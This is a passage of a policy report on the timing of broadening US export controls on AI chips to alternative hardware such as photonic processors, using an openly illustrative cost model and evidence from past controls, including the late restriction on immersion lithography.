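# When to broaden AI hardware controls: real options, regret and robust decision making under technological surprise

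## The decision: what today's hardware controls cover and what could escape them

Compute governance means influencing how artificial intelligence (AI) develops by regulating the computing hardware it needs. Governments do this mainly through export controls, which require sellers to get a licence before shipping certain goods to certain countries. Since October 2022, the United States has been expanding such controls on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, primarily to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies.

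These fab-centred controls rely on the small number of factories ("fabs") that make advanced chips and the few machine makers that supply them. Alternative hardware, meaning computing devices other than mainstream digital silicon chips, may not depend on those factories at all. Examples are photonic processors, which compute with light, and analog processors, which compute with continuously varying signals. If such a device became good enough for frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) while still outside the controls, that would be a hardware surprise. This is unlikely but would matter greatly.

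A regulator who takes the possibility seriously must decide when to broaden the controls to a class of hardware or equipment they do not yet cover. Broadening them today burdens an industry that may never cause a problem, but if the regulator waits, the control may come too late. A middle course is to spend a little now on being able to broaden them quickly later. Economists and policy analysts have tools for such decisions. Real options analysis puts a value on being able to act later, regret analysis compares each choice with the best one in hindsight, and robust decision making tests policies over many simulated futures. No published study appears to apply all three to the timing of AI hardware controls, so the worked example below is built from general methods and its numbers are not findings.

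### Why governments can control computing hardware

AI systems need data, algorithms and computing power, and governments have a poor record of restricting data and algorithms. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Anyone who downloads a published method can copy it at almost no cost. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that hardware ("compute") is easier to govern because governments can detect it, deny access to it and measure it, and because few firms make it.

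Detection is possible because frontier AI needs a great deal of equipment in one place. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading chip when Sastry and colleagues wrote, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling, and the building needs permits and a power supply. Some sites could still be hidden underground or inside other industrial plants. Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A user must own the chip or rent time on it, and two users cannot occupy the same capacity at once. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed and memory, so rules can set numerical thresholds.

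The supply chain is narrow at several points. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for chips at the 10-nanometre (nm) node and below, where a node is a generation of chipmaking technology and smaller numbers mean more advanced ones. TSMC's most advanced production depends on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light of very short wavelength. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes them, after decades of development and billions of dollars of investment. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market in designing graphics processors for data centres. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips, the goods being controlled, made up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a narrow rule need not affect ordinary computing.

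Detectability, excludability and quantifiability would largely carry over to alternative hardware. A photonic computer is also a physical object in a building, and its owner can also refuse to share it. It might be harder to detect if it used much less power, and a speed score designed for digital operations might fit it badly, but these differences would weaken the properties without removing them. Supply-chain concentration may not carry over, because it is specific to one way of making chips. Concentration also makes control much more practical, since a regulator who can watch a few suppliers has less need to watch thousands of buyers. Sastry and colleagues treat it as the factor that strengthens the other properties, and they warn that it could change over time.

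### What the United States controls in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes and administers these rules. The rules cover chips, chipmaking equipment and, since November 2026, remote use of chips located in other countries.

The rules for chips use performance thresholds. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which combines the number of operations a chip carries out per second with the number of bits in each operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, applies such thresholds to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Officials judge applications case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 TPP and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, as with Nvidia's H200.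 Applications for more powerful chips face a presumption of denial. The exporter of a qualifying chip must also meet conditions such as testing by an independent US laboratory and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half of the product's US volume. The rule loosened controls on the H200, which previously faced a presumption of denial.

Equipment controls apply one step further up the supply chain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) added restrictions on chipmaking machines. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, their stated goal is to impair China's ability to produce advanced chips for AI. The same package added 140 organisations to the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties that face special licence requirements.

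Until late 2026, these rules left a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent the same chip in a data centre abroad. This was legal because the Bureau of Industry and Security had held in a 2009 advisory opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export regulations, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed the gap on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to any data centre in the world that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Commercial recommender systems, such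 as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule's scope and deadlines. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, or about 570 chips at the January rule's 21,000 line. Data centres that share resources through a network count together, so operators cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the load among sites. The rule also applies if a data centre changes its customers after the chips have arrived. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence, and the public may comment until 19 January 2027.

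The rule also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau regards as likely points of diversion. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. Chip factories abroad must already presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and the rule gives certain foreign designers fewer ways to overcome that presumption. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration published in January 2025 but that was never enforced.

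Congress may add more controls. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to put three export-control measures into the annual US defence bill. The MATCH Act, one of the bills before Congress, would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) estimates that this puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of bills on chip sales to China, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), which cites Politico.

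The November rule is a real case of broadening. It took effect three days after the bureau filed it for public inspection, but the decision to issue it came four years after the chip controls that cloud rental undercut. The rule covers more ways of reaching the same chips but no new kinds of chip, because its scope follows the existing legal classes for advanced chips and the computers that contain them. A data centre full of processors outside those classes would not count towards the 12,000,000 threshold, however much computing power it rented to Chinese customers.

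### How photonic processors could escape the controls

Photonic processors are the clearest example of how that could happen. An ordinary chip moves electrons through transistors, which get faster and use less energy as they shrink, so EUV machines matter a great deal. A photonic chip sends light through tiny channels and does arithmetic by altering and combining the beams. The channels have to suit the wavelength of the light, so they are hundreds of nanometres wide. Older factories can make them, and the finest lithography brings little benefit.

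*Controlling Light*, an analysis by Matthew Reynolds for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, collects early examples, from around 2023, of photonic chips made with older manufacturing processes. At the time, US-led equipment controls sought to deny China the machines for making logic chips below the 16–14 nm node. Researchers at Tsinghua University reported a chip combining light and analog electronics that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had made on a decades-old 180 nm process. They reported that it was 3,000 times as fast as a leading graphics processor on certain computer-vision tasks. The American company Lightmatter used a 90 nm process for its photonic parts. The chief executive of Lightelligence, a start-up with Chinese funding, told an audience in Suzhou that photonic chips did not depend much on the manufacturing process and that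 the technology was not restricted. Some commentators in Beijing saw a strategic opportunity, including the economist Chen Wenling of a government-backed think tank, who named photonics as a field where China could "change lanes and overtake".

Photonic processors are promising for AI because of their potential at matrix multiplication, which Reynolds says makes up more than 90% of the work when a trained neural network answers a query. But they are still far from delivering a hardware surprise. The impressive speed figures come from developers and cover narrow tasks. Photonic machines also need conventional electronics, so fab-centred controls still have some effect. Lightmatter's supporting electronics, for example, used a 12 nm process, which falls within the restricted range. Reynolds judged practical optical computing to be "possibly years, if not decades away". Sastry and colleagues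 were more dismissive in 2024, calling it "mostly speculative".

Since then, funding and institutions have grown faster than the science has advanced. In June 2026 Shanghai gained a state-backed laboratory for photonic computing chips. *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a joint effort of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Lightelligence, whose shares rose roughly 380% on their first day of trading in Hong Kong in April. But *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI* (Jiang, 2026) reports the laboratory's director as saying that researchers must still overcome fundamental scientific challenges to reach the performance that theory allows. The rise in share price is evidence of effort and of investors' hopes, but only weak evidence that photonic chips will ever train a frontier model.

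Liu (2026), in *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*, reports a company's claim that it can mass-produce optical chips by nanoimprint, which presses a pattern into a coating like a stamp. The method would need neither EUV machines nor the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) ones. Observers dispute whether it can deliver the volumes and yields industry needs. If it can, even a complete ban on ASML's sales to China would not stop production of these chips. Regulators would have to name the chips themselves or the imprint equipment. Whether current chip definitions cover photonic processors depends on their wording.

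### Three kinds of surprise

A new device, a new way to make existing chips, or a reduction in the computing that a given AI capability requires could each weaken today's controls. Public debate often fails to distinguish these developments, although they call for different responses.

New manufacturing methods have already surprised regulators. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, recounts that in 2022 SMIC produced 7 nm chips with older DUV machines, well beyond what experts had thought possible. SMIC used multi-patterning, which splits one fine pattern into several coarser exposures. Harithas also relays reports that Huawei was testing a prototype EUV source and aiming for volume production in 2027. These methods produce ordinary digital chips, which existing thresholds already describe. But the controls also assume that a country without certain machines cannot make such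 chips, and that assumption fails. The natural remedy is to control more machines, materials or services.

Hardware controls matter less when developers need less compute. Each year a developer needs fewer operations to reach a given level of performance, and some specialised systems need relatively few. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took about a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. Harithas expects China to seek algorithms efficient enough to make chip controls less relevant. Adding a new class of device to a control list would not prevent this. Sastry and colleagues argue that although efficiency gains let developers match older systems with less compute, the most capable systems will still come from the few actors with the most hardware, as long as larger training runs keep yielding better models. That argument does not cover dangers from less capable systems.

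This report examines the decision about new devices, because for them the question is whether and when to add a class of hardware to the controls. It uses new manufacturing methods as evidence because they have a dated record of how far experts underestimated an evasion and how long governments took to respond, whereas no alternative device has yet tested the controls. The comparison is imperfect, since a new way to make a known chip involves fewer unknowns than a new kind of computer with no mature software. The categories can also overlap. Nanoimprinted photonic chips, for example, would be both a new device and a new manufacturing method.

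Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review their lists and thresholds at least once a year, partly because a new technology may have appeared that no rule covers yet. This recommendation doesn't address what regulators should do when a device looks promising but remains unproven.

### A worked example: act now, wait or prepare

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the structure of the decision. Over a ten-year period, a hardware surprise occurs with probability *p*, initially set at 5%, or about half a percent per year. The regulator has three choices, and costs are in arbitrary units.

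Acting now means broadening the controls today. This costs 10 in compliance, lost trade and friction with allies, whatever happens. The example assumes that a control already in place prevents all the harm from a surprise.

Waiting means doing nothing yet. The loss is zero if no surprise comes and 100 if one does, because the hardware spreads before any control can contain it.

A regulator that prepares spends 1 now, for instance on drafting the rule and monitoring the technology, so that it can broaden controls fast. If no surprise comes, it spends nothing more. If one does, the regulator spends another 10 on the control, and society suffers harm worth 20 before the control takes hold, for a total of 31. The 20 reflects the time it takes to notice the new hardware, decide and enforce. That time may be long even for an alert government, since Harithas's CSIS paper suggests that the United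 States might discover major Chinese advances only one to two years after they happen.

The expected cost of a choice is the average of its two costs, weighted by their probabilities:

- Act now: 10 × (1 − *p*) + 10 × *p* = 10
- Wait: 0 × (1 − *p*) + 100 × *p* = 100*p*
- Prepare: 1 × (1 − *p*) + 31 × *p* = 1 + 30*p*

| Choice | Cost without a surprise | Cost with a surprise | Expected cost at *p* = 5% |
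|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| Prepare | 1 | 31 | 2.5 |

At 5%, preparing costs half as much as waiting and a quarter as much as acting now. A regulator who considered only waiting or acting now would wait.

The break-even points show how much these rankings depend on the guess of 5%. Acting now and waiting have the same expected cost when 10 = 100*p*, so acting now is better than waiting when *p* exceeds 10%. Preparing matches waiting when 1 + 30*p* = 100*p*, which gives *p* = 1/70, or about 1.4%. It matches acting now when 1 + 30*p* = 10, which gives *p* = 30%. Waiting therefore has the lowest expected cost below about 1.4%, preparing from there to 30%, and acting now above 30%. Two analysts who put the chance at 3% and 25% should both recommend preparing.

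That wide middle range depends on the assumed costs, and two of them are questionable. The first is the harm done before a prepared control takes effect. If it were 50 instead of 20, a surprise would cost the prepared regulator 61, and preparing would be cheapest only from 2.5% to 15%. At 80, the range shrinks to a single point at 10%, and above 80 preparing is never the cheapest choice. A drafted rule is worth little if officials notice the new hardware too late to use it. The second is the cost of preparing. With the delay harm back at 20 and *p* at 5%, preparing beats waiting only if it costs less than 3.5. A programme that starts as cheap monitoring and grows into a permanent licensing office could exceed that.

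The example also assumes that the control works perfectly once it is in force. People evade existing controls through smuggling and other workarounds, and an imperfect control would raise the cost of a surprise for both the regulator who acts now and the one who prepares. The cost of 10 for broadening is also a placeholder, which can be tested against the measured costs of past controls.

The example omits three more things that affect the choice. First, rival states and firms do not react. In practice, a government that expects a control may stockpile equipment, and a control already in force may push it harder towards the very technology at issue. Second, the regulator learns nothing during the ten years. In reality, laboratories publish results and companies ship products, so a regulator who waits can change course before the surprise is complete, and waiting may cost less than 100*p*.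 Third, analysts may disagree about *p*. At 1%, waiting has the lowest cost, at 1 against 1.3 for preparing. At 35%, acting now has the lowest cost, at 10 against 11.5 for preparing. The record of past hardware surprises is too short to show which estimate is right.

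## What it costs to act too early and too late

Past controls give some idea of what goes into the running example's two main numbers, the 10 for broadening and the 100 for an uncontrolled surprise. Even a well-timed control has some costs, such as lost sales. The regulator has acted too early if the danger never appears, since those costs are then wasted, and too late if the danger does appear and the control arrives after the hardware has spread.

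### Lost sales and research budgets

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) measured how American suppliers fared after the Bureau of Industry and Security put one of their Chinese customers on the Entity List or a similar list. They compared these suppliers with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before each listing to three years after. Relative to the comparison group, the affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its average level, while capital spending did not drop significantly. Around the time of a listing, suppliers' shares lost 2.5% more than standard market models predict, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all 156 of them.

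The suppliers gave up more business than the lists required. They ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list and formed 60–68% fewer new ones in China. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared further controls, or feared that an unlisted customer would pass goods to a listed one. Over three years, the suppliers did not make up the loss with new customers at home or in allied countries. Mutual funds that held these suppliers' shares also had lower returns, according to *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli.

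The $130 billion reflects the profits that investors expected the suppliers to lose, so adding it to lost revenue would count much of the same damage twice. It also covers listings from 2010 to 2022 rather than one rule. For the revenue and employment estimates, the researchers dropped 17 of 156 cases because the supplier's largest share-price fall did not come at the first listing. Selecting cases partly by the market's reaction could inflate the estimates, although the researchers report similar but noisier results when they include every case.

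*CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports similar spillovers from a different control. After the United States restricted certain exports to Russia in 2014, affected American firms exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries. Their average payroll also fell.

For a single company, the damage can come within weeks. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weakened chip designed to comply with earlier rules. NVIDIA (2025) took a charge of $4.5 billion for excess stock and purchase commitments, and could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. Fortune (2025) reported in May that Nvidia projected a further $8 billion of lost H20 revenue for the following quarter. These sums overlap, so they cannot be added together. They were also small for Nvidia, which earned $18.8 billion on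 revenue of $44.1 billion in the quarter of the write-down. A June article in Fortune (2025) quoted the view that Nvidia had too many better opportunities to bother reworking and retesting the chips for other buyers. Nine months after the H20 decision, the bureau was ready to consider licences for the H200, a more powerful chip, in the same market, which could allow future sales but would not recover those Nvidia had missed.

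Lost sales could also do lasting damage by shrinking research budgets. A chip company spends heavily before it sells its first chip, and a smaller market spreads that cost over fewer sales. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes this argument in *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023). ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) models a complete and sudden break with China, in which US firms lose about $77 billion of chip sales in the first year, while South Korean firms gain $21 billion and EU firms $15 billion. Extending controls to one new class of hardware would cost far less than a complete break.

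The evidence on research is mixed. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no harm, but it covered only thirty firms, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes, and strong demand for chips may have hidden an effect. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) cites other work in which US suppliers of controlled products became less innovative. The steady capital spending in the New York Fed study fits the view that the controls did little harm to research, since it suggests that firms cut staff before long-term investment.

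### Foreign substitutes, allies and retaliation

When American firms stop selling, foreign firms may take over the business. Bonnet and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre tracked monthly exports of 32 categories of chip-related goods from January 2017 to August 2024. They estimated the effects of four rounds of US controls by comparing controlled products with uncontrolled ones. US exports of chips to China fell by 21%. US exports of chipmaking equipment did not change significantly, but equipment exports to China from the other producing countries rose by 66.2% on average, or about $11.45 billion above the earlier annual level. The increase was 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan. Exports fell only from Taiwan, whose chip industry is closely tied to America's.

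Some of that increase was probably stockpiling by Chinese firms that expected tighter rules, so it may overstate the lasting shift. But the rise in foreign equipment sales became visible after about eight months and then persisted, so a country that broadens its controls alone may have less than a year before suppliers in other countries benefit.

American toolmakers also moved production abroad. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen, compares the three largest US equipment makers' sales in China with US exports there. Sales rose from 1.1 times exports in 2016 to 3.1 times in 2024 because the firms increasingly shipped from other countries. Industry sources told Allen that much of this change began as a legal way around rules that covered only shipments from US soil. Applied Materials and KLA committed to large expansions in Singapore, and Lam Research built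 its largest plant in Malaysia. Dropping a control later will not bring this production back to the United States.

Friction with allies and retaliation are harder to quantify. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another Washington think tank, favours tighter controls on lithography. But AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, predicts deep diplomatic friction with the Netherlands and probable Chinese countermeasures. ASML's sales to China were nearly $12 billion in 2024, more than a third of its revenue, so the Dutch government has a lot to lose. The rule on remote access from November 2026 could cause friction with other partners, because in it the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a worse status under US export rules.

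### Licensing work and badly aimed definitions

Licensing rules can deter sales as well as add paperwork. In 2007 the United States adopted the China Military Catch-All Rule, which required a licence for certain products if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were meant for military use in China. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how small and medium-sized exporters struggled to work out their customers' military ties. Many avoided any sale that might expose them to penalties. A programme for approving trusted buyers in advance did little to help, because most Chinese firms could not meet its requirements.

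The bureau corrected part of that rule before it took effect. Its 2006 draft covered 77 categories of physical goods. After public comments, officials reviewed each item's military relevance, the volume of US exports and whether other countries sold it, then removed 18 categories. A regulator who broadens controls in a hurry may have to skip the public comments and review.

The government abandoned a much larger control, the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule, without enforcing it. The bureau announced in May 2025, four months after publication, that it would rescind the rule, but formal repeal took another 18 months. Because nobody had to comply with the rule, we can't use it to measure how much enforcement would have reduced sales. But the episode suggests that a government can back out of a control fairly cheaply before enforcement begins, even if some companies have spent money preparing for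 it.

A definition can also burden the wrong people. Suppose a regulator worried about photonic processors controls the machines that make them. Because older factories can make photonic parts, the control would have to cover older lithography equipment. ASML shipped 374 deep-ultraviolet machines in 2024, and only 129 were the immersion type used for advanced chips. The other 245 can serve factories that make chips for cars, aircraft, industrial machinery and consumer electronics. If photonic processors then failed, or developers made them by nanoimprint instead, the regulator would have burdened these civilian buyers without any benefit.

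### Immersion lithography: a control that came late

The best-documented late control is the one on immersion lithography. An immersion machine is a deep-ultraviolet machine with a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the silicon wafer, which focuses the light more sharply (Lee 2026, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). With multi-patterning, it can make chips for which most manufacturers would use EUV.

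The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. The US equipment controls of October 2022 left many immersion machines available, and the Dutch government closed much of that gap only in September 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres describe the interval as a two-year window for stockpiling. They estimate that Chinese firms bought close to 90 immersion machines in 2024 alone, worth $5–7 billion and making up about 70% of ASML's sales of that type. *Lithography War*, by the pseudonymous industry commentator @lithos_graphein (2026), cites an estimate of 350 in operation.

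Chips made this way are expensive. A modern 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and for the dozen or so most critical layers a factory must expose the wafer two to four times, compared with once on an EUV machine. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese factories use one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. They also report estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's and that as few as 20% of the chips it produces work. The chips also lag behind the frontier. Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, a phone processor made by SMIC, was the most advanced Chinese chip when it launched in late 2025. Lee cites an assessment by the research firm SemiAnalysis that it performed like the chip in a three-year-old flagship phone.

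The late control let a great deal of equipment through to China, but China still makes few advanced chips. Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that the machines bought in 2024 could support several million 7 nm-class wafers, assuming they run almost without stopping and factories use them for advanced chips. Actual production has been much smaller. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI accelerators in 2025, and most contained silicon that TSMC had made before sanctions took effect. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) puts Huawei's production capacity at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and forecasts a fall to 2.2% in 2027. In July 2026, Liang and Li still considered SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate problem for Chinese AI chips than their design (*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*).

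Before the October 2022 controls, knowledge also reached China through foreign toolmakers, who could help Chinese customers plan advanced factories, install machines and solve production problems. According to industry sources cited in Allen's CSIS paper, this help sometimes included paid research on advanced processes. Chinese engineers will keep what they learned even if a government stops further training visits. In December 2024 the United States restricted software that helps deep-ultraviolet machines make finer patterns, but Chinese engineers have reportedly continued developing their own.

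China has also begun to make the machines. The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* reported in July 2026 that the state-owned company Aishengna planned to make about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and that these machines were far from matching ASML's. According to Tom's Hardware, the first units will test production lines rather than make chips in volume, and ASML makes 130 machines a year. Even at 20 a year, Aishengna would need four and a half years to make as many machines as China bought in 2024.

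*'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents the news as an embarrassment for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that in June had expected commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. But five test machines are not commercial scale, and the forecast could still prove right. For now, denying China foreign machines or servicing would still have an effect. Immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often provides it.

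### Do controls speed up substitution?

Fortune (2025) reported in August that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long complained that export controls encourage Chinese alternatives. Huang has sales at stake, but disinterested analysts make the same argument. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that US restrictions have "turbocharged" China's efforts to remove American tools from its factories. If so, one drawback of broadening controls early is that it creates competitors sooner.

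Allen, at the same think tank, answers that China was determined to replace foreign equipment anyway. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. A more detailed roadmap in 2015 set targets for domestic production of immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. The modern series of US chip controls began only in April 2018, with restrictions on the telecommunications company ZTE. China also became dominant in solar cells and highly competitive in electric cars without US export controls.

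These plans prove intent, but they cannot show how fast Chinese firms would have moved without the controls. Estimating that requires comparing similar Chinese firms that did and did not face a control. For the 2007 rule, Liu and colleagues compared firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported only goods in the 18 categories dropped from the draft rule. Imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% of their earlier average. Imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign sellers did not fill the gap. The affected firms raised research spending by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%. Among Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods, patent applications related to those goods more than quadrupled.

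This is good evidence that controls increase effort, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Electrical machinery, which includes semiconductors, was one of the two largest groups of controlled goods, but not of dropped goods. China had launched its semiconductor programmes only a year earlier. The main comparison adjusts for local conditions and for each firm's earlier growth and innovation, but not for national programmes aimed at particular industries. Some of the 49.1% could therefore be due to Chinese industrial policy.

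More research also does not guarantee a working substitute. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) estimates that being placed on the U.S. Entity List reduced public and private companies' revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, although most firms appear to have survived. The true losses would be smaller if firms shifted business to new sister companies, which the researchers could not observe. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese firms replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones and kept about the same number of suppliers in total, but that count does not measure whether the new goods are as good.

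Allen's figures suggest that Chinese equipment makers have grown steadily rather than in a sudden jump. Research spending at the eight largest listed firms grew very fast after 2015, both before and after the US controls, though growth has slowed somewhat since 2021. But the figures leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries and the state-owned lithography company SMEE, where a response to lithography controls would be most likely to appear. China's roadmap called for the immersion machines before 2025, but production did not begin until mid-2026.

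Lifting the controls would not end China's programme. But Allen accepts that they made its government and companies keener to replace foreign tools, and the 2007 evidence suggests that a control also prompts research that would not otherwise have happened. How much research on alternative hardware a control would prompt depends on what China imports. A control on foreign photonic equipment would at first slow Chinese laboratories that rely on it, but would also give them a reason to replace it. It would have little effect on laboratories that already use domestic equipment.

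### Which costs a regulator can undo

A mistaken control does less damage than its initial cost suggests if the regulator can repeal it and recover most of that cost. Acting late also does less damage than it first appears to if the control can still contain hardware already delivered.

| Error | Cost | Can later action undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | Lost sales | Partly: new sales can resume, but past ones and stock made for one market may be lost |
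| Too early | Smaller research budgets | Partly: spending can recover, but delayed projects stay delayed |
| Too early | Foreign substitutes | Mostly not, once buyers have redesigned their factories around them |
| Too early | Production moved abroad | Mostly not: the new factories remain |
| Too early | Retaliation | Partly: it requires the other government to agree |
| Too early | Friction with allies | Partly: trust can recover slowly |
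| Too early | Licensing work | Mostly: the work stops on repeal |
| Too early | Badly aimed definition | Mostly: officials can amend the text, though buyers may already have switched |
| Too late | Hardware already delivered | Partly, while it depends on foreign parts and service |
| Too late | Know-how | No |
| Too late | Established domestic industry | No, though denying components can slow its growth |

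Some mistakes of acting too early or too late are easier to reverse than others. An early control on a product with no foreign competitor may do little lasting harm once it is repealed, but if rivals are ready to step in, exporters can permanently lose a market after a few years of control. How much these differences should affect when to act depends on what the regulator can learn by waiting.

### When a late error is worse

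In the running example, acting early loses 10, which is wasted if no surprise comes. If a surprise does come, waiting loses 100 instead of 10, so the avoidable loss is 90, nine times the loss from acting needlessly. But at a 5% chance of surprise, the early error is 19 times as likely as the late one, so its average loss is larger, at 9.5 against 4.5. A regulator who looks only at the size of the worst outcome will therefore broaden controls too often.

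In general, acting now costs less than waiting when the probability of a surprise exceeds the cost of the control divided by the harm it prevents. The table below varies the two numbers. As in the original example, the cost of preparing is 1 and a fifth of the full harm occurs before a prepared control takes effect.

| Cost of broadening | Harm from an uncontrolled surprise | Acting now beats waiting above | Preparing is cheapest between |
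|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 1.4% and 30% |
| 2 | 100 | 2% | 1.3% and 4.5% |
| 40 | 100 | 40% | 2.5% and 65% |
| 10 | 50 | 20% | 3.3% and 45% |
| 10 | 200 | 5% | 0.7% and 18% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% and 4.3% |

Suppose the chance of surprise is 5%. A narrow control on photonic processors, imposed now while few companies sell them, might cost 2, slightly less than the 2.1 for preparing. A control on older lithography equipment, which has many civilian buyers, might cost 40 to impose now, against 5 for waiting and 4 for preparing. The two controls may address the same threat, so the regulator has to choose a control's breadth and timing together. The narrow control is worth its cost only if it stops the hardware from spreading, which it won't do if Chinese firms can make the processors at home.

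In the last row, where a surprise would do harm worth 1,000, acting now has the lowest expected cost even if the chance of a surprise is only 5% (10, against 11.5 for preparing and 50 for waiting). Analysts who agree about the technology and the costs to industry can therefore still disagree about when to act, because they differ on how much harm uncontrolled frontier AI would do, which studies of export controls do not measure.

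Suppose that broadening controls cost American suppliers $130 billion in market value, the New York Fed study's total for all the listings it covered. At a 5% chance of surprise, acting now would beat waiting only if a surprise did more than $2.6 trillion of harm. A control on today's small photonic industry should cost far less, and the harm needed to justify it would be proportionally smaller.

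The lithography case also suggests that the loss of 100 may be too high. The running example assumes that a regulator who waits can do nothing once the surprise arrives, yet the late controls on immersion machines still limit China's output. Suppose a late control costs 10 and prevents half the harm. A surprise then costs the regulator who waited 60, and acting now is better only if the chance of a surprise is above about 17%, rather than 10%. At 5%, waiting costs 3 on average and preparing costs 2.5, so the case for preparing is much weaker. Late controls on lithography still work because Chinese factories depend on ASML for parts and service and have few domestic machines to replace them. If a photonic chip could be made in an old factory with Chinese equipment, foreign governments would have nothing comparable to withhold, and 100 would be a better estimate of the loss than 60.

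## The value of waiting, and when waiting costs more than it saves

The running example leaves out what a regulator could learn by waiting. Since the 1970s, economists have worked out the value of postponing a decision to learn more, mostly for natural resources, business investment and pollution rules. Their best-known result is that a decision-maker should take an irreversible step only if its expected benefits exceed its costs by a margin, sometimes a large one.

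This result, which seems to favour patience about broadening hardware controls, comes from problems in which only acting is irreversible. If new hardware spreads while the regulator waits, the spread is hard to reverse too.

### Keeping a choice open

Two papers from 1974, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, started this line of work. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, summarise their shared result that it is best to hold back from an all-or-nothing, irreversible step, even at some loss, when its benefits are uncertain and the decision-maker will learn more about them.

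McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, illustrate the point with a canal through Everglades National Park in Florida. A government can postpone the canal and still build it next year, but it cannot restore the park's ecology if it builds the canal and then regrets it. Building therefore has a hidden downside, the loss of the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call the value of that chance quasi-option value.

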